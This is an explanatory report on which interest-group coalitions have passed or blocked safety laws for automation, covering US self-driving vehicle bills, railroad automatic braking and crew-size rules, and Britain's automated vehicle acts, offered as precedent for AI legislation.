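# Which political coalitions have passed safety rules for automation, and what that suggests for AI law

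## The groups that fight over automation laws, and what each wants

Automation laws govern machines that take over work people used to do, such as trains that brake on their own, trucks and taxis that run without a driver, and software that sets the pace of a warehouse worker. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures pass these laws, and the same five kinds of organization take part in most of the fights over them: labor unions, insurers, trial lawyers, disability groups and manufacturers. Their alliances change from one bill to the next. A coalition here means groups that publicly back or oppose the same bill, whether or not they coordinate or share a motive. Their record on vehicles and workplaces is among the closest precedents for the question now before Congress of whether anyone can gather enough support to pass an AI safety law.

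### Five groups and their stakes

Companies that build or run automated vehicles want one national rule and limited liability. The main group representing them in Washington is the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Ford, General Motors, Uber and UPS. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), AVIA's chief executive urged the Senate Commerce Committee to write a federal framework for self-driving vehicles and argued that the lack of one handicaps American firms against Chinese rivals. In its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce counted thirty-four states with their own laws on self-driving vehicles and called the result a "patchwork".

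These companies propose federal preemption, a national law that overrides state or local rules on the same subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into two kinds. Congress can write the override into a statute (express preemption), or a court can infer it from the statute's structure and purpose (implied preemption). Implied preemption can surprise the legislators who wrote the law. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a case about a car without a driver's airbag, the Supreme Court found that the preemption clause in the federal car-safety statute did not itself displace state injury claims, but held that the claims were still preempted because they conflicted with federal safety regulation. Preemption can therefore reduce a manufacturer's liability as well as simplify the rules it must follow. Defenders of broad preemption cite uniform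 rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be free to experiment and state courts to compensate people whom regulators failed to protect.

Unions want to protect jobs, working conditions and safety, and the leading union in road transport is the International Brotherhood of Teamsters. Its central demand is a human operator requirement, or "driver-in" rule, under which a trained person must be aboard an automated vehicle. How much that person would have to do depends on the vehicle's level of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 handles both while a person constantly supervises, and at Level 3 the vehicle drives itself but calls on the human in specific situations. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human within set areas or conditions,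 as with today's robotaxis, and a Level 5 vehicle would need none anywhere. In a set of principles for federal lawmakers, the Teamsters (2023) asked for a human operator at every level, who would hold a commercial license and be subject to the usual limits on hours.

The Teamsters also asked for wage replacement for displaced drivers, advance disclosure of employers' plans to use automated vehicles, and a guarantee that no employer could use the vehicle's data recorder to discipline the operator. On preemption, the union took a position between the manufacturers and the defenders of state power. It wanted a federal law that would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in place, while manufacturers want federal law to override the stricter ones. The Teamsters have already won some of their demands by bargaining. Their national freight contract for 2023 to 2028 bars ABF Freight,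 which employs 7,000 truck drivers, from using autonomous vehicles without a driver from the bargaining unit, according to *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* (2025) in Reason, a libertarian magazine.

For a century, insurers have predicted losses by rating drivers. Once software drives, they must rate the software, and for that they need the manufacturer's data. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) represent insurers in most of these debates. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation to state legislators who oversee insurance, APCIA asked that automated systems record how they were operating in a crash, "like a driver's recollection", and that insurers get the record on reasonable terms.

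Insurers also want to recover what they pay out. An insurer that has paid a claim can take over its customer's right to seek payment from whoever caused the crash, which lawyers call subrogation. A law that shields manufacturers from suit would prevent insurers from recovering money from them, so APCIA opposes blanket immunity. It also opposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for owners or manufacturers, and prefers to let the existing state system adapt. These companies want insurance to remain under state control as well. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that APCIA opposed the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill on automated vehicles that never mentions insurance, "as currently written" because of its preemption language. NAMIC shared the worry but hoped to work with the sponsors.

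Trial lawyers represent injured people, usually for a share of whatever the client recovers, so they want to keep the courts open to injury claims. Linda Lipsen (2026), chief executive of their national organization, the American Association for Justice (AAJ), set four conditions for any law on autonomous vehicles in *Transportation issues take center stage in Washington*: a specific entity responsible for safe driving, limits on forced arbitration, the preservation of legal rights and traffic laws, and public access to safety information. Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends a customer's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A passenger may accept one by tapping through the terms of service to hail a ride. In *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*, AAJ lawyer Daniel Hinkle (2026) told Maryland legislators that in such proceedings the company picks the arbitrator, the process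 is secret and the loser cannot appeal even a legal error. Hinkle opposes forced arbitration, and companies would dispute parts of his description, but it explains why trial lawyers rank limits on the practice above almost everything else they want.

The lawyers' work also depends on the private right of action, a provision that lets injured people sue under a law instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Even when a legislature grants this right, a company can send its own customers' suits to arbitration. The lawyers have a financial interest as well as a principled one. In January 2026 Lipsen also opposed a California ballot measure, promoted by Uber, that would have guaranteed crash plaintiffs at least 75 percent of any settlement and so capped their lawyers' fees.

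Disability groups want autonomous vehicles that disabled people can use, and protection from biased systems. Many disabled people cannot drive, and a driverless vehicle could give them independence, but so far wheelchair users mostly cannot get into one. The National Council on Disability (NCD 2026), a federal advisory agency, reported that the companies giving fully autonomous rides use small vehicles and offer no wheelchair-accessible ones. In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026) warned that research and recent anecdotes suggest some vehicles do not learn to detect people seated in wheelchairs, people with service animals or people with darker skin. The letter's nineteen signatories included the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD), the best-known group that spans all kinds of disability. The consortium asked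 for binding access standards, room for stricter state and city rules, and a ban on forced arbitration, and it enclosed draft bill text.

Disability groups agree with industry on some questions and not others. Farrah told the same Senate hearing about United for Autonomy, an alliance that includes AVIA, the Chamber of Commerce and organizations of blind and disabled people. Three of its members, the American Council of the Blind, the National Council on Independent Living and the United Spinal Association, also signed the consortium's letter. They joined industry in asking for a federal law, but joined the consortium in asking for terms that industry has good reason to resist. AAPD's page *We Will Ride* names Uber, Waymo and Zoox as supporters of its work on accessible vehicles. AAPD also signed the letter, so the money does not show that it softened its demands. But the money is a reason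 to check which provisions a disability group asked for when its name is on a bill, especially since disability organizations have disagreed openly about robotaxis in Washington, D.C.

### Where a bill can die

A group that cannot win a majority may still get its way by stopping a bill at one of the many stages in Congress that political scientists call veto points. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to act on it. Most bills stop there because committees receive far more than they can pursue. If the chair does act, members vote on amendments in a session called a markup and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the House, majority party leaders choose which bills reach the floor. In the Senate,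 one member's objection can block quick agreement to take up a bill (giving notice of an objection in advance is called a "hold"), and ending a filibuster, or unlimited debate, usually takes three-fifths of the senators. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

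A bill becomes law when the President signs it, when Congress overrides a veto, or when the President neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days while Congress is in session. Approval by a committee or a single chamber is not enough. State bills go through a similar process that ends with the governor. To get a bill passed, sponsors often offer a carve-out, which exempts a named group, product or industry, to an opponent who would otherwise fight the bill. They also often attach their measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is under strong pressure to pass. Farrah, for example, asked for the federal framework to be attached to the 2026 renewal of surface transportation programs, which pays for highways.

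### Two theories of who gets regulation

Which of the five groups prevails may depend on who benefits from a policy and who bears its costs. In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students to study how regulatory agencies worked, partly to test the theory that industries simply capture their regulators, which he doubted. *The Politics of Regulation* (Wilson, 1980) sorted the results by whether a policy's benefits and costs fall on a few people or are spread over many.

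| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest group politics | Client politics |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics, as with a tax loophole, a small group benefits and lobbies hard, while the many people who bear the cost barely notice. Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse, and its laws should be the hardest to pass because the few who would pay have a much stronger reason to organize than the many who would benefit. The federal car-safety law of 1966 is an example, since it benefited everyone on the road and its costs fell on a handful of manufacturers. One possible explanation for why it passed appears in the abstract of a history of auto safety held by the NCJRS (1989), a federal research library. The four big carmakers had little presence in Washington and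 hardly any capacity to act politically.

That case supports a revision to Wilson's grid. The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces "concentrated" and "spread out" with "organized" and "unorganized", because politics partly determines who bears a policy's costs, so the distribution of costs cannot also explain the politics. The chapter's example of an unorganized group is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. The people whom driverless trucks will injure next year are in the same position. Trial lawyers and insurers are already organized, and some of what they want is what those people would want, so the two groups have more influence on automation politics than their numbers alone would give them. A rule requiring a driver in the truck belongs in a different cell, interest group politics, because truck drivers and truck developers are organized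 on opposite sides.

Bruce Yandle's theory explains how different groups come to support the same rule. Yandle, an economist, joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and found that some people in the regulated industries feared the council would get rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses as its model a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their competitors for a day. The two groups don't need to speak to each other, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. In Yandle's theory, a cause with broad public appeal gives politicians a reason to pass a rule that also moves money or jobs toward an organized group.

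Critics of driver-in rules make this charge against the Teamsters. The opinion piece *Embracing the future*, in the Washington Examiner, treats safety as cover for protecting jobs. Reason made a similar case, citing 81 percent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles of Waymo's driverless passenger service, but robotaxi data is weak evidence about heavy freight trucks. The union's own list of demands is better evidence for the charge, because it calls for an operator at every level of automation, however well the system performs, which is hard to justify by safety alone. But Yandle's theory does not require the Baptists to be wrong. A rule can save both jobs and lives, and whether a driver in the cab prevents crashes is a factual question that doesn't depend on the union's motives.

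### When a coalition can take credit

A group's registered position on a bill is the easiest evidence to find that the group mattered, but also the weakest, because it shows that the group was in the coalition but not that anyone in office cared. In California, the staff analysis of a bill lists the organizations that registered support or opposition. Congress publishes no equivalent list, so researchers have to work out the sides from testimony, letters and press statements.

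An amendment traceable to a named group's request is much better evidence of influence. Hinkle's written testimony gives a usable baseline because it lists what the Maryland bills lacked: a named company legally responsible for each vehicle's safe operation, a state permit that officials could refuse or revoke, and a ban on forced arbitration. Anyone can compare a later version of the text with that list. But the disability consortium also asked Congress for an arbitration ban, so if one appeared in a federal bill, neither group could take sole credit. A requirement that the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility standards, draft standards for autonomous vehicles would be much clearer evidence of the disability groups' influence.

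Votes and timing are a further check on a group's influence, particularly when the group changes sides. In 2018 the trial lawyers turned against a Senate self-driving bill days after backing one section of it (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*). If legislators who usually follow a group switch when it does, and little else changed that week, the case for influence is fairly strong. Researchers who study lobbying have formal versions of these checks. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) finds shortcomings in three of them: process-tracing (following a decision step by step), attributed influence (asking people which groups had influence) and preference attainment (comparing the outcome with what each group wanted).

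When a bill passes, a group's support for it proves little by itself about the group's influence, because groups often back bills that would have passed anyway and officials have aims of their own. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* compares government to a sailboat, with interest groups as the wind and tide and officials as the skipper and crew who steer. The 1966 car-safety law had several causes, though someone who looked only at the list of supporters would credit consumer advocates with all of it. The advocates campaigned for the law, but carmakers also failed to mount a defense, road deaths had been rising, and researchers on crash injuries had supplied the technical groundwork.

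The same caution applies even more to bills that fail, because most bills fail regardless of who opposes them. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined ninety-eight issues and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns did not change policy. A Cato Institute review of the book adds that groups defending existing policy often don't need to mobilize at all. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* credited labor groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, with blocking industry-backed bills in at least eight states. That may well be right, since the unions campaigned openly and the bills stopped. The claim would be much better supported in any state where the bill had already cleared a committee, or had the votes to, before the unions campaigned against it.

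## Railroads: mandatory automatic braking and the two-person crew

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 set the first substantive federal safety rules for American railroads. It required power brakes that the engineer could work from the locomotive, and couplers that locked automatically, so that workers no longer had to step between moving cars. Its chief campaigner was Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who went to the car builders' conventions year after year to ask for the equipment. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, the rail unions were "surprisingly passive", managers opposed the reform as quietly as possible, and by 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. The law, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, gave companies until January 1, 1898,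 to comply. The financial panic of 1893 helped the railroads win an extension. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) puts the new deadline at 1900, and at 1903 for air brakes.

### How positive train control stops a train

More than a century later, Congress ordered the railroads to install brakes that work without the engineer. The system, called positive train control (PTC), is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where crews are at work, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026, footnote).

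A computer in the locomotive stores a map of the line and its speed limits. The dispatching center radios it how far the train may go and where there are temporary slow zones. Devices beside the track transmit the settings of the signals and switches ahead. The computer works out the train's position from satellite signals and the turning of the wheels. (Amtrak's route between Washington and Boston relies on transponders between the rails.) From the train's speed, weight and length and the slope of the track, it keeps recalculating the distance the train needs to stop before the next red signal or slow for the next curve. As the margin shrinks, a screen and an alarm warn the engineer. If the engineer still does not brake enough, the computer applies the brakes and stops the train. The system does not detect a car stuck on a crossing or a person on the track.

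### From the first recommendation to the 2008 law

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. It first asked for this kind of system after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. Train control was on the board's list of most wanted improvements from the list's first year, 1990, until Congress acted. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had the power to order the equipment, but concluded more than once that it would cost far more than the accidents it prevented. The railroads agreed, and also pointed out that no existing system would work when one company's locomotive ran on another company's track, which happens all over the country.

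Bad accidents in those years did not lead to a mandate. In 1987 an Amtrak train hit locomotives that had run past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, killing sixteen people. In 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, went through a misaligned switch, struck a parked train and released chlorine, killing nine.

The House passed a broad rail safety bill in October 2007, and the Senate passed its own version on August 1, 2008. On September 12, a Metrolink commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages, and the NTSB later named the lack of positive train control (PTC) as a contributing cause. California's two senators, Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, pressed for an early PTC deadline. The Senate approved the final text on October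 1 by 74 votes to 24, and President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16. It required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous gases. Rail unions supported the act, which also gave train crews longer rest.

Chatsworth therefore explains the bill's timing, and probably why the railroads had so little room to bargain over the deadline, better than it explains the bill itself. The NTSB's contribution was less visible and harder to replace. When the crash came, the board could name one device that would have stopped that train, and it had been recommending that device for thirty-nine years. The unions supported this part of the law but did not write it. In Wilson's terms this was entrepreneurial politics, because the benefits were spread over every passenger while the cost fell on a few dozen railroads, and it is hard to see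 such a mandate passing under ordinary circumstances.

### The extension of 2015 and what delay cost

When the FRA wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated about twenty dollars of cost for every dollar of safety benefit, and the railroads kept citing that ratio. They also had technical trouble, since they had to buy radio spectrum and put up thousands of antennas. By 2015 Congress's auditors were reporting that most railroads would miss the deadline.

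The railroads then warned that on January 1, 2016 they would stop carrying toxic chemicals and would keep passenger trains off much of their track, because running either would break the law. In response, chemical and fertilizer producers, who often fight the railroads over freight rates, joined them in asking Congress for an extension, as did commuter lines that could not afford to finish on time. The NTSB had put meeting the 2015 deadline among its most wanted improvements for that year. In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people in the kind of accident PTC prevents. Congress still granted the extension, attaching it to a must-pass, short-term renewal of highway funding that President Barack Obama signed on October 29. The new deadline was the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had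 made enough progress. The FRA announced at the end of December 2020 that PTC was running on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of route the law covered.

During the extension, between 2016 and 2018, three accidents on track where PTC was not yet working killed eight people: a head-on collision of freight trains in Panhandle, Texas, an Amtrak derailment in DuPont, Washington, and an Amtrak collision in Cayce, South Carolina. The NTSB counted over 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths. That is about six deaths a year, while the system cost the industry more than $10 billion. This is why the FRA found that the costs exceeded the benefits, and why no one ordered the system on those grounds alone.

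### The campaign for two-person crews

Automatic braking also gave the railroads a better argument for taking people off trains. According to the Eleventh Circuit, crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The rail unions, chiefly SMART-TD and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), which is part of the Teamsters, want the law to require both, similar to the human operator requirement for trucks.

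Several states passed laws requiring two-person crews, including California in 2015, Nevada and Colorado in 2019, and Ohio and Minnesota in 2023. The federal effort began after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, causing explosions and fires that killed 47 people. A month later the FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew size, but its working group could not agree. The agency proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. In 2019, under President Donald Trump, it withdrew the proposal and declared that the withdrawal also overrode state crew laws. A federal appeals court in California threw out that action in 2021. In an opinion quoted in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*, Judge Consuelo Callahan objected that the agency had gone from proposing a two-person minimum to imposing a one-person maximum without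 following the usual procedure.

The FRA tried again in 2022 and received around 13,500 comments, of which more than 98.5 percent favored the rule. SMART-TD credits its members' letters with building the record. The final rule of April 2024 requires two crew members by default, with exceptions that depend on the railroad's size and cargo:

| Railroad | What it must do to run with one person |
|---|---|
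| Small or regional, with a one-person operation at least two years old | Notify the FRA and adopt set safety rules; may keep carrying hazardous materials |
| Small or regional, starting a new operation without hazardous materials | Notify the FRA and adopt the same safety rules |
| Small or regional, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Get FRA approval |
| One of the largest freight railroads | Get FRA approval |

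To get approval, a railroad must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. This is close to a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The unions did not get everything in the 2022 draft, which would have banned one-person crews outright on trains carrying hazardous materials. The FRA dropped that ban and let small railroads start other one-person operations without asking permission. But it also tightened the test for approval, which in the draft had been only "consistent with railroad safety". Luczak, in *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*, reports the view of Railway Age's editor that the rule makes one-person operation "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The FRA also expects its rule to override the state laws that the unions had won.

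Six railroads and two trade associations sued. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them, and sixteen states supported the FRA. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one, and it remains in force. Trump was president again by then, and this time his administration defended the rule in court. BLET gave the administration "full credit". FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reported that the railroad associations said they were considering their options.

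### Whether a second person prevents accidents

No one has shown statistically whether two-person crews have fewer accidents. In 2016 the FRA conceded that it had no conclusive data either way. In 2019 it said it knew of no accident involving a one-person crew that a second person would have prevented, and it blamed Lac-Mégantic on the operator's failure to follow rules. A study that the Association of American Railroads (AAR) commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman likewise found no concrete evidence that trains with two-person crews were safer.

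This absence of evidence means less than it seems to, because there is no large group of one-person trains on comparable routes to study. All of the largest railroads' main-line trains still carry at least two people. The FRA's accident form also recorded how many people were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab, a gap the NTSB asked the FRA to close in 2016.

The unions and the FRA therefore base their case for two-person crews on what conductors do. The agency listed eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. It cited research describing the engineer and conductor as a team who catch each other's errors, and it raised concerns about freight trains, some of which are now nearly three miles long. A retired engineer testified that when a small child on the track ignored the horn and bell, the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and saved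 the child's life. Others described conductors separating a stopped train to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. The FRA also said the rate of accidents caused by human error rose more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022.

That last figure is the weakest part of the case. As Judge Elizabeth Branch pointed out in dissent, the agency never connected those accidents to crew size, and the big railroads were running two-person crews throughout. Branch also objected that the FRA's estimate of the rule's cost, $6.6 million over ten years, left out the wages railroads could otherwise save by dropping conductors. The FRA answered that railroads already using two people would face no new cost. The majority considered the claim of lost savings speculative because railroads can still apply to use one-person crews.

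The stories support the narrower claim that a second person sometimes helps once something has gone wrong. The court decided only that the FRA could reasonably expect the rule to prevent accidents. The majority accepted public comments as evidence and reasoned that when accidents are rare and catastrophic, waiting for statistical proof means waiting for accidents to happen. The union's letter-writing campaign mattered a good deal because the letters became part of the legal justification for the rule.

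### The attempt to put the crew rule in a statute

A later administration could repeal the regulation, so the unions also want Congress to write it into law. They got an opportunity in February 2023, when a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and officials burned off its vinyl chloride. Within weeks, JD Vance, then an Ohio senator, and other senators introduced the Railway Safety Act. It would have required two-person crews, although the East Palestine train had three people aboard and derailed because a wheel bearing failed. A Senate committee approved the bill that year, but it never reached a floor vote.

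The Railway Safety Act came back in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that the draft highway bill of May 17 omitted the act, that Trump endorsed it that week while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, and that the House Transportation Committee added it on May 21 by 54 votes to 11. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the amendment, and BLET thanked all six by name. The committee then approved the whole bill 62 to 2, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026).

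The crew mandate was adopted four days after it was omitted, with a presidential endorsement in between. This is good evidence of union influence, though that influence ran through Trump's interest in union voters as much as through the committee. The disaster gave the bill its name recognition and its Ohio sponsors, but it was not a reason for the crew mandate. The Association of American Railroads (2026) made that its main complaint, objecting to "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety". The NTSB had pressed for automatic braking for decades, but on crews it asked only for better data. The crew mandate has had to rely on the unions because, unlike PTC, it did not follow a disaster that justified it.

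Supporters have not yet got the rail safety measure through Congress. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that in July Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's Environment and Public Works Committee, was leaning against attaching it to any temporary highway extension. After the November elections, Davis (2026) urged the next Congress in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* to discard the House bill and write a new one.

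## Britain: how insurers and carmakers got a self-driving law

Britain has passed two laws on self-driving vehicles, while the American bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets out who pays when a car that is driving itself hurts someone. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers which cars may drive themselves and which company is legally responsible for how they drive. Conservative governments passed both, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the second and moved up the start date for part of it.

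### The insurer pays first

Ordinary motor insurance covers what a driver owes to other people. If software was driving, perhaps no driver was at fault, and an injured person might have to sue the manufacturer and prove a defect. In 2016 the government proposed to deal with this by making motorists' policies cover the manufacturer's product liability. After a consultation it settled instead on one policy that covers the car whether a person or the software is driving. The law firm Clyde & Co calls this the "single insurer" approach in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018).

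Under the first part of the 2018 Act (*Automated vehicles*, 2022), if a vehicle on the government's list of self-driving vehicles causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driving seat can also claim. Apart from two exceptions concerning software, no contract can exclude the liability, so a passenger could not sign away the right to claim in an app's terms of service. Once the insurer has settled, it can recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

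Suppose a car driving itself on a motorway fails to brake for a van that has stopped without its hazard lights on. In this example, which uses invented figures, the van driver claims £200,000 for injuries and £20,000 for damage to the van. The car's owner, who was in the driving seat, claims £60,000 for injuries. A court finds the van driver a quarter to blame, which cuts that claim from £220,000 to £165,000. The car's insurer pays the van driver £165,000 and the owner £60,000, a total of £225,000. The Act does not cover damage to the car itself.

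The insurer can then recover the £225,000 from the manufacturer if it proves that the manufacturer would have been liable to both people for those amounts. Otherwise, the insurer bears the loss. Either way, the van driver already has the money. If the owner had ignored a software update that the owner knew was critical to safety, the policy may allow the insurer to refuse the owner's £60,000. The insurer must still pay the van driver, but it can reclaim that £165,000 from the owner as far as the policy provides.

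For the insurer this is close to strict liability, which American insurers oppose for owners and manufacturers. In exchange, British insurers got a legal right to pursue the manufacturer. Carmakers benefited too, because a victim whom an insurer has already paid has little reason to sue them. But carmakers still face claims from insurers, which have more money and information than most crash victims. In 2024 the insurance lawyers at Browne Jacobson saw a move towards manufacturers providing the cover themselves, to avoid the cost of arguing with insurers over whether the software had failed.

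### What the 2024 Act requires

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe how vehicles get permission in stages. A vehicle first goes through type approval, the technical check that any new model needs. The transport secretary then decides whether it can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. This permission, called authorisation, covers particular features in particular conditions, such as motorways in daylight.

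The safety standard comes from a statement of principles that the transport secretary must publish. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. PACTS (2024), a road-safety council that advises Parliament, called it a high bar. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so officials will have to choose a substitute. The Act also gives officials some discretion, because an individual vehicle has to be "acceptably safe" and the principles guide that judgment without settling it.

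Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. A public register names the company, which must give regulators a safety case and appoint a manager responsible for supplying them with information. Hiding or misstating information relevant to safety is a crime. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a fault or compensate people, and search its premises with a warrant. If the vehicle does not need anyone aboard who could drive, a licensed operator must also look after its maintenance and insurance and know where it is. American trial lawyers have asked Congress for similar rules.

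When the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. They must still be awake, sober and qualified to drive, stay off the phone, and take over when the car signals them to. They remain responsible for insurance, parking and children's seatbelts. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the immunity does not cover bad driving after the handover, which is also judged against the standard of a careful and competent driver.

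The Act also provides for inspectors who, much like the NTSB in the United States, study crashes without assigning blame and make non-binding recommendations. Under the Act, it is a crime to market a car as self-driving if the government has not authorised it, or to promote driver assistance in a way that could make people think they need not watch the road. This applies to advertising from anywhere in the world that is likely to reach British buyers.

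Driverless taxis and buses come under a separate permit, which replaces taxi, private hire and bus licensing. For a taxi-like service, each local licensing authority in the area must consent. Permit holders must publish reports on passenger safety and on how they serve older and disabled passengers. This reporting duty is weaker than the binding access standards that American disability groups want, because a company can meet it by reporting that wheelchair users cannot enter its vehicles.

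### Four years of consultation before the bill

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission are public bodies that review the law and recommend reforms. According to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* (2022), they began work on self-driving in 2018 at the request of the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. Between November 2018 and December 2020 they ran three consultations, held more than 350 meetings and analysed over 400 written responses. Their January 2022 report made 75 recommendations, most of which the 2024 Act enacted.

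The Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022) recommended a clear legal line between features that assist a driver and features that replace one. Insurers needed that line because it decides when the 2018 rule applies. Carmakers could use it to tell customers when the person at the wheel was no longer responsible for the driving, and safety bodies wanted to stop drivers from trusting their cars too much. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the carmakers' trade body, publicly supported the Act, as did large insurers such as AXA.

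Unions gained the least from the process. The Act does not require a human operator or provide wage replacement for displaced drivers. When the government consulted on passenger permits in 2025, it received 169 responses, including nine from insurers, nine from the self-driving industry and two from trade unions, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). The number of responses is a poor measure of influence, but the permit rules that followed protect drivers' jobs no more than the Act does.

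### Which amendments succeeded

The bill started in the House of Lords on November 8, 2023, and became law on May 20, 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Two days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election. Almost all the argument was about how strict the safety test should be and to what extent the vehicles should serve disabled people.

| Change proposed | Proposed by | Result |
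|---|---|---|
| Compare vehicles with a "careful and competent" human driver | Lord Tunnicliffe (Labour), then the government in its own words | In the Act |
| Consult industry, road users and road-safety groups on the principles | The government | In the Act |
| Make roads "significantly better for all road users" | Lords Hampton and Liddle, Baroness Randerson | Not adopted; the Act has "better" |
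| Raise "acceptably safe" to a "high" standard, and "acceptably low" risk of breaking traffic law to "very low" | Labour | Not adopted |
| Accessibility, interoperability and public engagement | Lord Holmes (Conservative) | No general access standard; reporting duties for permit holders |

The "careful and competent" wording was partly a win for Labour. Lord Tunnicliffe's version is among the committee amendments in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]*. UK Parliament's later list shows that Lord Davies of Gower, the minister in charge of the bill, put a similar phrase into clause 2 at the next stage. But the government had already made the standard a policy goal in August 2022. Labour got ministers to write it into law, which made it harder to abandon later, but ministers gave up little by agreeing.

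When peers tried to strengthen the test in January 2024, the government refused, objecting that the new phrases were open to interpretation. In the Commons committee that March, a Labour member answered that the courts would invariably have to interpret them (Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2024)). The government's objection was weak, because "acceptably safe" is at least as open to interpretation as "high". Ministers more likely kept "acceptably safe" because it leaves the judgment mostly with the transport secretary.

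Lord Holmes, a blind former Paralympic swimmer, proposed the accessibility changes, as he recounts in *Automated Vehicles Bill*. At the report stage, another peer doubted the logic of asking for access from the start. Holmes replied, in *Amendment 8*, that even the Palace of Westminster, a protected historic building, was now fairly accessible because people had made changes and compromises. The government later set up a panel to advise it on access to automated passenger services and promised guidance on good practice, but neither has legal force.

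### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The government now expects the full 2024 Act to take effect in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles is in force, so no car has yet been assessed against the "careful and competent" test. In June 2025 ministers decided to bring in passenger permits early for pilot services, and the permit rules took effect on May 15, 2026. A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for 12 to 18 months. Burges Salmon notes in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* that pilot vehicles must be on the 2018 Act's list, so the insurer-pays-first rule covers them.

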